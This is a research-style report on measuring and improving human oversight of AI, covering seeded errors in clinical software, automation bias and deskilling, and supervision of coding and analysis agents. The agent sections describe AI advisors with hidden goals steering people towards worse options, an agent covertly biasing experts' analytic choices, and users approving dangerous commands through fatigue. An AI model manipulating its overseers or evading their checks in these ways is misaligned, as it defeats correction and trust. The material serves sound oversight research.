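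The hospital should base its seeded errors on mistakes the software has made, including subtle ones, and have two specialists confirm that each is wrong. Some should be omissions, such as a scan with a clot and no flag. If the hospital uses only obvious mistakes, it will overestimate how many real ones its doctors catch.

Measuring appropriate reliance also requires a set of outputs known to be right, because a doctor who rejects everything would catch every seeded error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses signal detection to score how well people check work, which accounts for both missed errors and rejections of correct outputs. The paper also advises test designers to work out in advance what score someone could get with the least effort. An overseer who approves everything scores as well as the software does but catches no errors.

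Seeded errors should be rare and look like any other case. If the software is wrong on 2% of scans and the hospital adds errors to another 1%, the number of errors rises by half. At that rate, 40 seeded errors require 4,000 scans, or ten working days in a department that reads 400 a day. The hospital should spread the seeded errors at random over doctors and shifts, including the last hour of the night shift. It must also replace them regularly, because doctors will recognise a case their colleagues have talked about.

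The hospital should tell staff that it seeds errors, why, and who sees the results, but not which cases contain the errors. Doctors who discovered a secret test would have good reason to resent it, and doctors who expect punishment for a single miss may start querying everything. Knowing about the test probably makes doctors check more carefully than usual, but if the hospital runs it all year, patients benefit from that extra care.

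No seeded error should be able to harm a patient. The safest method is to use copies of old scans under fictional names and never alter the output for a real patient. As soon as the doctor signs the report, the system should reveal the test and block any treatment order. It should also keep the case out of medical records and the software's training data. Because seeded cases take time from real ones, the hospital may want to pause them when the queue is long, but then it will learn nothing about the hours when doctors are most likely to miss something.

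Suppose the doctors catch 26 of 40 seeded errors, a catch rate of 65% with a 95% interval of about 50% to 78%. If the software is right 95% of the time, then under the break-even rule doctors can override up to 3.4% of its correct outputs before review lowers accuracy. That limit is 2.6% at the low end of the interval and 4.1% at the high end, so a hospital whose doctors override 3% of correct outputs can't tell from this test whether their review helps. With 160 seeded errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 57% to 72%.

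An average can also hide a serious weakness. The doctors might have caught 25 of 30 wrong flags but only 1 of 10 missing ones, which would mean they hardly look at scans without a flag. If one doctor accounts for most of the 14 misses, the misses aren't independent, so the interval is too narrow.

The hospital can use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors doctors missed. If doctors corrected 13 of the software's own mistakes over the same period and they catch 65%, the software made about 20 mistakes and the doctors missed 7. The ends of the interval give between 4 and 13 missed errors. If real errors are harder to spot than the seeded ones, the true number is higher.

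### Override rates, logs and drift

As DLA Piper warned, a low override rate can be a good or a bad sign. Suppose two hospitals each log 10 overrides in 1,000 cases. At the first, the software made 10 errors and the doctors corrected them all. At the second, it made 50 errors, and the doctors corrected 5 and changed 5 right answers to wrong ones. Both hospitals have a 1% override rate, but the first ends up with no wrong decisions and the second with 50. Raees and Papangelis make the same criticism of studies that report only how often people agree with an AI or switch to its answer.

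A log is more useful when it includes the software version, whether the doctor opened the scan, and the patient's eventual diagnosis. The hospital could also use the judge-advisor design in daily work by hiding the software's output in one case out of 20 until the doctor has recorded an answer. Answering first might change how doctors behave. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with predictions of whether defendants would be rearrested, and found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction and people who saw it immediately. Guo and colleagues think this finding should be re-examined, because the best achievable score differed between the two groups.

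Results can drift over time because the software, the patients or the doctors' habits change. Habits can change quickly. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who received recommendations, with or without explanations, lowered their threshold for answering yes between the first ten cases and the next ten. Raees and Papangelis note that few studies follow reliance over longer periods.

To notice drift, the hospital can work out how much its figures normally vary. If doctors override 2% of 1,000 outputs a month, the number of overrides should nearly always fall between about 7 and 33. If there are 40 in a month, the hospital needs to find out why. The override rate alone isn't enough to identify the cause, since the software may have got worse or the doctors may have become more suspicious. Seeded errors help to distinguish the causes. If overrides fall while the catch rate for seeded errors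 stays the same, the software has probably improved. If both fall, the doctors are probably checking less carefully.

Small audits won't reveal such a change quickly. With 40 seeded errors a quarter, a fall in the catch rate from 65% to 45% has slightly less than an even chance of being statistically significant. The hospital should follow the trend over several quarters and look into a worrying drop even if it isn't yet statistically significant.

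## Reducing over-reliance and under-reliance

If doctors follow clot-detection software on scans where they shouldn't, their hospital can teach them more about AI, change when they see the software's answer, or change what the screen shows alongside it. Ideally, the change helps doctors tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than just making them accept more or fewer answers overall.

### Training people about AI errors

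In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate outputs critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical references. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

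Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice in three of six cases averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This gap understates the harm in the three flawed cases because it averages over all six. If the second group also scored 84.9% on the three cases with sound advice, it scored only about 62% on the other three.

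The trial shows that flawed advice harms even trained physicians' performance, but it doesn't measure the effect of the training, because all 44 physicians had taken the course. Researchers would have to give the same flawed advice to physicians without the training, who might have scored 73% or 60%. Because both groups had AI, the trial also can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

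General courses may do little, because a physician who knows that language models make mistakes still has to notice when a recommendation is wrong for a particular patient. Training in a narrower skill can work well, as it did for the gynaecologists who learned to turn percentages into counts. A hospital would therefore probably do better to show doctors 20 clots that its software missed than to give them another lecture on automation bias.

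### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Medicine has long used checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and similar measures to interrupt quick judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite evidence that these measures improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias does. They applied the idea, which medicine calls cognitive forcing, to AI-assisted decisions, using designs that make people think for themselves. They argue that people rarely examine each recommendation and instead follow or ignore the AI based on a general impression of how good it is, so adding explanations won't help if people don't study them.

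In their experiment, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements. In one forcing design, people chose before they saw the suggestion and could then change their choice. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it.

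Together, the forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but they didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. An employer who introduced such a design could expect complaints, and the staff least inclined to check the AI might gain the least.

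Three later studies with medical participants varied the order: Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues' *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), and the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues.

| | Everett and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Schlicker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
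| Participants | 70 US physicians | 153 primary care physicians and 623 members of the public | 48 physicians and final-year medical students |
| Task | Written cases | Photographs of skin | Heart sounds, normal or abnormal |
| Performance of the AI alone | 87% | About 79% for physicians' cases, 83% for the public's | 90%, then 60%, 50% and 0% |
| AI's answer first | 85% | No clear difference in final accuracy | 65% in the last block |
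| Person's answer first | 82% | No clear difference in final accuracy | 52% in the last block |

Everett and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the physician's. Physicians scored 75% without AI, so both orders helped. The three-point difference between the orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher.

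This may be partly because the AI's second opinion wasn't independent. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI went second, and 3% when it went first. The AI sometimes followed the physician's answer even when told to ignore it. A hospital can avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer, and hiding the result until the physician has finished.

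In the study by Xu and colleagues, everyone judged 12 photographs twice. One group answered alone and then with the AI, and the other answered with the AI and then reconsidered with its answer hidden. The two groups' final accuracy differed by an estimated 0.5 points among the public and 2 points among physicians, both well within chance. But seeing the AI first seemed to make people more deferential. The researchers classed people as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. Seeing the AI first raised the share of deferential people by 8.4 points among the public, which was not statistically significant. The largest rise among physicians was 19 points, in the group that also saw explanations written by a language model.

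This measure of deference is crude. The physicians identified only 11.5% of the conditions correctly without AI, and each saw only two or three wrong AI answers. A physician who ignored the AI would probably have missed all of those cases too, and would have counted as deferential. The physicians' low accuracy without AI also weakens another finding, that wrong advice barely affected their accuracy, because it could not have fallen much further.

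Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, concludes that clinicians catch AI errors only if they think for themselves first. Final accuracy was about the same whether or not people saw the AI's answers first, which doesn't support so strong a claim. Xu and colleagues do report that people did worse on the AI's wrong answers when they saw those answers first, but then they presumably did better on its right ones.

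Schlicker and colleagues told participants that their AI had been 96% accurate in testing, then made it less accurate in each block of ten heart sounds. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Some participants judged each sound before seeing the AI's answer. Their unassisted answers did not become less accurate over the blocks, so the AI's advice was what lowered their final accuracy. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so accuracy there is the share of its errors that participants caught. This was 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first and 52% for those who judged first.

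Few participants realised that the system had got worse. After the experiment, 12.5% mentioned it unprompted, and 37.5% reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes.

Judging first may not really be harmful, because the experiment had only 24 people in each group. Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year students. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, which may itself have confused people. But the experiment is a good reason not to treat judging first as a dependable safeguard against a failing system.

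### Why the order has such different effects

Judging first gives people an answer of their own, but no information about whose answer is better. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time on a yes-or-no question and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If they make mistakes independently, they disagree only when exactly one of them is right, so the doctor would estimate her own chance of being right in a disagreement as

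(0.75 × 0.04) / (0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.96) ≈ 11%

It then makes sense for her to switch to the AI's answer, even if she has already written down her own. But if the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50% without her knowledge, she is right in 75% of disagreements, and switching makes her answers less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest something similar: participants' confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, perhaps because they took the stated 96% as a reason to doubt themselves.

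The same reasoning could explain why the three studies disagree. The AI that Everett and colleagues used was better than the physicians, so deferring to it usually helped. The one in the skin study was right about four times in five, so extra deference helped in some cases and hurt in others. The heart-sound AI became much worse than its users believed, and answering independently first couldn't correct that belief. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and different tasks and small samples may account for some of the disagreement.

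Judging first therefore makes most sense when people are about as good as the AI, know roughly how accurate it is, and have time to form a view. It also shows which cases need a second look. Xu and colleagues propose asking a second person whenever the AI's suggestion substantially changes someone's first assessment. The doctor in the earlier example, who switched to the software's answer on 20 of 100 scans, would ask a colleague to review those 20. Six of the switches were mistakes, so the colleague would have a fair chance of finding an error.

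### Warnings about particular cases

A warning on a doubtful output helps people decide where to focus their effort. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and deliberately put serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. The rating was the average from three language models of different families.

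Physicians who got this information scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true effect could be anywhere from trivial to large. This evidence is better than the evidence for training, because the researchers compared people with and without the remedy. The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the case ratings, but the ratings probably matter more, since the benchmark figure is the same for every recommendation.

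A wrong rating can do harm in two ways. A red light on a right answer may lead a doctor to change it, and a green light on a wrong answer may lead the doctor to stop checking. Suppose doctors catch 30% of the AI's errors without ratings. With ratings, they catch 70% of the errors marked red but only 10% of those marked green, because green makes them relax. If *s* is the share of errors that the rating marks red, the overall catch rate is

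0.7*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*)

In this example, a rating that marks 80% of errors red raises the share of errors doctors catch from 30% to 58%. A rating that marks only 20% of errors red lowers that share to 22%, so doctors would be better off without it. The rating helps only if it marks more than one in three errors red.

Models that learned from similar text may share mistakes, so three of them could agree on a wrong diagnosis and rate it green. They would probably detect errors inserted by a researcher more easily than errors they all tend to make. A hospital should therefore test these ratings on its AI's past errors.

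A far larger share of warnings would also be false in practice than in the trial, where half the cases contained errors. Suppose the rating shows red for 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If half the answers are wrong, 89% of the red warnings are correct. If 5% are wrong, 1,000 cases produce 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so only 30% are correct. Doctors might learn to ignore the warnings, as operators do with alarms that are usually false.

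A general accuracy figure can also mislead if it goes out of date, as the 96% in the heart-sound experiment did. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect a malfunction, because they can track results across many patients. A hospital that shows doctors an accuracy figure should remove it as soon as monitoring suggests it no longer holds.

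### Getting people to use good advice

Making people more careful does not help people who already reject good advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, even when they have seen the algorithm do better overall. If an algorithm makes 10 errors in 100 forecasts and a colleague makes 20, someone who switches to the colleague after one bad forecast doubles their error rate.

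In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the same researchers found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A shop manager who doesn't trust a sales forecast of 500 units might accept it if she can change it by up to 5%. The limit keeps her from making a good forecast much worse, since she can move it by only 25 units.

The same limit on adjustments prevents her from correcting a bad forecast. If a road closure will cut sales to 200 units, an adjustment of 25 is almost useless. The limit therefore suits routine forecasts but not safety checks, where the overseer must be able to reject an output completely. It also has no obvious equivalent for a yes-or-no diagnosis.

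People also leave useful tools unused because the tools are inconvenient. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports the TRICORDER trial, which randomly assigned 205 British general practices to get AI stethoscopes or to carry on as usual. The stethoscopes analysed 15 seconds of heart signals for signs of heart failure and two other conditions. Practices given the stethoscopes diagnosed no more heart failure than the others; their rate was 0.94 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02).

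Clinicians hardly used the AI stethoscopes. In practices with about 702,000 registered patients, 972 clinicians recorded 12,725 examinations, or about 13 each. After 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using the stethoscopes or used them infrequently, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*. The researchers told Imperial College London that the device added steps to appointments and worked poorly with electronic health records, Medcalf reports in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*. Sending the result straight to the patient's record might fix these problems, but letting doctors adjust the output wouldn't.

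Some of the disuse may have been reasonable, since two-thirds of the people the stethoscope flagged for heart failure didn't have it. Patients whom doctors examined with it were 2.33 times as likely to get a heart failure diagnosis as similar patients in the other practices. In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley warns against reading too much into this result. Doctors chose whom to examine, so the comparison wasn't random, and the researchers could include only about half of the patients examined. The trial therefore shows that supplying the device wasn't enough, but not how much regular use would help.

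Doctors can also reject correct advice from a tool they use. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five US cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds with and without AI. Half showed a severely narrowed aortic valve. The AI identified all 100 severe cases, but the cardiologists found 79.4% of them without its help and 83.8% with it, an improvement that was not statistically significant.

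Most of these errors involved a form of the disease in which the pressure difference across the valve is lower than doctors expect in a severe case. With AI, the cardiologists found 97.4% of the typical severe cases but only 71.7% of the severe cases with a low pressure difference. They seem to have trusted that familiar sign over an AI that was new to them. Telling them that the AI is accurate in general may not be enough, because they could reasonably suspect that it is less accurate on unusual cases. Showing them its results on this form of the disease would address that doubt.

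Following every flag would have caused some errors, since the AI also flagged 18 of the 50 moderate cases. Its perfect score on severe cases may also overstate its accuracy, because it applies clinical guidelines to ultrasound measurements, and the experts who set the correct diagnoses presumably relied on much of the same information. The cardiologists did get some use from the AI, reading about 24% faster with it, so a hospital that measured only speed would have considered the system a success.

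### Losing the skill to check

Even an overseer who relies on AI appropriately today may become less able to do so. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the practice people need for the work it leaves them. Designers automate the routine work and keep an operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. The operator's skills fade from lack of use, but failures are unusual situations that demand more skill than the routine work did. The first operators can draw on years of manual experience that their successors never had. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

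The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021 but still performed some colonoscopies without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before the change, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

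Other differences between the two periods might explain the result. The study was observational, and the later group contained fewer women and more patients under sedation. The researchers adjusted for patient differences, but Zhou thinks some bias probably remains. The researchers also didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell by less than the study could reliably detect, and the number of advanced adenomas didn't change.

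Three months is also a short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill, so they may instead have paid less attention on days without AI. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) reports that the researchers suggest people who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. The patient is no better off either way, but inattention and lost skill need different remedies.

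A newer study found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The figures show how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
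| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

When differences between patients were accounted for, neither group did clearly better or worse after they stopped using the AI than before they started. The less experienced doctors had improved while they used it, which suggests that the AI helped them without teaching them much.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors switched between working with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors worked without it for a whole period after using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable help from the AI, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. With only 13 doctors, some of whom did few colonoscopies in the last phase, the Norwegian study could have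 missed a modest decline.

People who rely on AI while they are still learning a skill may never acquire it. Scientific American describes a trial at Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant scored 50% and the others 67%. The assisted engineers did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, a skill they would need to oversee an AI that writes it.

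Regular practice without AI is the obvious remedy for declining skill, but if the AI works, patients miss its benefit during that practice. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. If a doctor switched the AI off for 100 of every 1,000 patients, about eight more people with adenomas would go undiagnosed. If the AI were unavailable for another 50 patients, and practice prevented the whole six-point decline seen in Poland, about three more people would be diagnosed. On these figures, practice on real patients does more harm than good unless the AI is unavailable in more than about 13% of cases.

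The calculation leaves out the benefit of having a skilled doctor when the AI is in use but misses something. It also depends on how much the AI helps at a given hospital. A trial at Zhou's hospital found no significant difference between results with and without AI, so practising without it there would do patients little or no harm.

The doctors in the Polish study already had regular practice without AI and their results fell anyway, which is another reason to doubt this remedy. If the cause was lack of attention, more unassisted work won't help unless doctors also learn what they missed. Recorded colonoscopies with known findings could provide that feedback without risk to patients. Bainbridge pointed out that simulators can't prepare people for faults nobody has foreseen, but they can keep basic skills in use. Having doctors answer before they see the AI's answer might also preserve skills,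 as Schlicker and colleagues suggest, even where it doesn't improve the decision.

Scientific American quotes Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, as saying there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". A trial could compare doctors who practise on recordings with doctors who don't, and test both groups without AI a year later. Until someone runs one, hospitals can track each doctor's unassisted results and offer practice to those whose results decline.

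## Overseeing AI agents that do the work

An AI agent uses tools such as files, databases and web browsers to carry out multi-step tasks. Suppose a hospital analyst asks one whether the clot-detection software has shortened the time to treatment. The agent opens three years of records, drops patients with no recorded treatment time, picks a comparison period, runs the analysis and drafts a report. The analyst sees a few permission requests along the way, then reads in a summary that treatment now starts 11 minutes sooner.

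This is harder to check than a flag on a scan. The agent wrote the summary, so the analyst learns about the dropped patients only if the summary mentions them. Many of the agent's choices also have no single right answer. Dropping those patients and estimating their missing times are both defensible, but the results may differ. The catch rate and wrong-override rate can't measure oversight of such a choice, because neither option is an error.

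People who delegate more of a task to an agent may finish more of it but do it less well. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent, while thinking aloud, to take a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often split the task into parts and examined the agent's work, which left them less time to finish. Participants chose how much to delegate, and weaker analysts may have chosen to delegate more, which could also explain the invalid solutions.

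### A trial of who makes the judgement calls

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested whether experts still make the important choices when an agent does the analysis. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, which means working out from data whether one thing caused another. Each participant advised a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or end a subsidised advisory service. The cooperative's board wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3–4%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). Anthropic ran the study, and participants worked with its coding agent, Claude Code.

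The analysis involved four choices, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists along with the final recommendation:

- measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost
- compare farms after adjusting for their differences, or compare how much each group changed over time
- assess the whole membership or only the farms that enrolled
- count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more

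For each choice, and for the recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent's instructions were to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants didn't know about the coin flips or the instructions.

Participants chose the agent's side on 86% of the analytical choices, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An option was therefore chosen about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% of the time when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of the choices. Participants would have made the other 28% the same way whichever side the agent took, and half of those happened to match it.

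The agent's lean had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation: 17 points, not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Each participant made only one recommendation, so there was less data. But the agent also seems to have influenced the recommendation indirectly. In an unplanned analysis, the leans on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. A manager who examines only the final recommendation may therefore be checking too late.

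KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) found that participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. But the agent gave its view first in 77% of the decisions, so participants usually had no stated opinion to change. In 39% of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

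Participants rarely acknowledged this influence when asked afterwards to justify their choices. Although 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, only 15% mentioned the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. To an auditor who read only their written reasons, the decisions would have looked like independent judgement.

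The trial used one task with artificial data, and its instructions were written to exaggerate the agent's leans. The participants knew the methods but were new to the subject, and almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. More experienced participants weren't reliably less affected, but a sample of 50 could easily miss a moderate difference.

The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had begun. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing a method after seeing which one gives the best result. Such a choice is unlikely to explain an effect as large as 72 points, but the late registration warrants more caution about the smaller effects.

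### Whether the analysts were wrong to follow the agent

Accepting an agent's honest argument for a defensible option can be reasonable, especially when the agent also improves the rest of the work. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with AI, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. On those figures, the cooperative would have been better off with an analyst who followed the agent than with one who worked alone.

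In *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, Lasser (2026) was not surprised that the experts followed the agent, since researchers' choices of method have long affected their results. She also suspects that people are easier to influence on tasks that matter less to them, and she considers this task fairly low in stakes and neutral in values. The trial didn't vary the stakes, so it can't show whether the same analysts would have resisted more on a question they cared about.

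However, two options can both be defensible in general even if one suits the client better. Yield per hectare makes sense if the cooperative's members are short of land, and yield per unit of cost if they are short of money. An analyst should find out which applies rather than leave the choice to a coin flip. Those who switched sides may have heard a good argument, but the agent would have argued for the other option if the coin had landed differently. Asking it for the best case against its own advice would have helped them see this.

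Following the agent on any one choice was therefore not obviously a mistake. But the cooperative would probably take the analyst's signature as evidence that an expert had weighed the alternatives, when in many cases nobody had.

Accepting a plausible argument is riskier when one option is clearly worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisors about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Two of the advisors had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option, and they shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 86.8% of participants still called one of these advisors helpful and 78.9% the other, compared with 97.5% for a neutral advisor.

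### When several teams use the same agent

Agents can have consistent preferences even if nobody assigns them any. KIberblick reports that when Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without the hidden instructions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If several teams use this agent and reach the same conclusion, their agreement may reflect the agent's preferences more than the data.

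If five teams each choose between two equally defensible measures, and each team is equally likely to choose either, all five will agree about 6% of the time. If all five use an agent that favours the same measure, and each team follows the agent 86% of the time, all five will agree about 47% of the time. This probably overstates the difference, because an ordinary agent would argue less strongly than the one in the trial and analysts already share habits from their training. But a reader who treated the five reports as independent judgements would still be too confident.

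Other evidence suggests that agents don't always narrow the range of methods. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each analyse the same data 20 times to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy, and compared the results with those of 20 human research teams. Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code produced nearly three times as many versions of the analysis per run as Codex. Both agents' estimates were mostly close to the humans'.

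The two findings are compatible. An agent may try 50 versions of an analysis when its task is to explore a question, but keep favouring the same one when an analyst needs a single answer. The studies also used different models and tasks, and no human worked alongside the agents in the one by Alizadeh and colleagues.

That study also found that instructing Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis raised the share of runs that concluded in favour of the hypothesis from 10% to 90%, while the estimates barely changed. An overseer who checked only the numbers could miss this problem, so the overseer also has to check whether the conclusion follows from the estimates, preferably using a rule chosen before the analysis began.

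### Why frequent approval becomes automatic

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. When nearly all the requests are harmless, people stop reading them closely, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Like a low override rate, that figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But by June 2026, 62% of users had also, at some point, turned off all permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about terminal commands.

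In a study commissioned by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers did coding work and, partway through, saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Real users might do better, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. The decline over time may also be partly due to people who approve quickly, since they get through more requests and so make up more of those still being tested late in a session. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% for an obviously dangerous command is very low.

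Experienced users rely less on approving each step and more on watching and stepping in. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. The interruption rate was also higher among experienced users, at about 9% compared with 5% among newer ones, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of the same study.

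This could mean experienced users are better at noticing when to step in. But someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing a request, so they have less need to interrupt it. People who continue for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. The figures don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments, and they all come from one company's products.

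### Whether agents wear down their overseers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the way companies design agents damages the abilities people need to oversee them. The overseer is often also the user, who is trying to finish a job while judging whether each step is safe. The agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them, so the user falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do exactly what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

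They argue that the damage builds up and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to people who use agents, who they say also lose track of what the system is doing.

They also describe a feedback loop that could arise without any developer intending it. Developers may treat users' approvals as a sign that an agent did well, both in training and in evaluation. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which make careful checking less likely and lead to more careless approvals.

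The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven. The decline among Anthropic's testers fits the claim about fatigue, but a decline within one session is different from a lasting loss of ability. The evidence on skill loss among doctors is mixed. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a possibility and don't show that it has occurred. Some of their other evidence comes from people writing essays with AI, which is quite different from supervising an agent.

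The paper responds to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by pointing out that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. It partly accepts the objection that better tools will solve the problem, but maintains that no interface can compensate for long hours or targets that reward speed. To the objection that better-aligned agents won't need oversight, it replies that nobody has shown this yet, and that training on user approval could make matters worse if users aren't checking.

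Anthropic has responded to approval fatigue by asking people for approval less often. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look risky, and people approve individual actions only in some cases. When given the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 testers, the check blocked 937, or 89%.

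The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed, so having people approve everything as well would have added very little. This is a strong argument against using constant approval as a second safeguard, at least for commands like these. The developer Simon Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them act safely, but points out that the automated check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

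Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because Anthropic had an interest in the result and people may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

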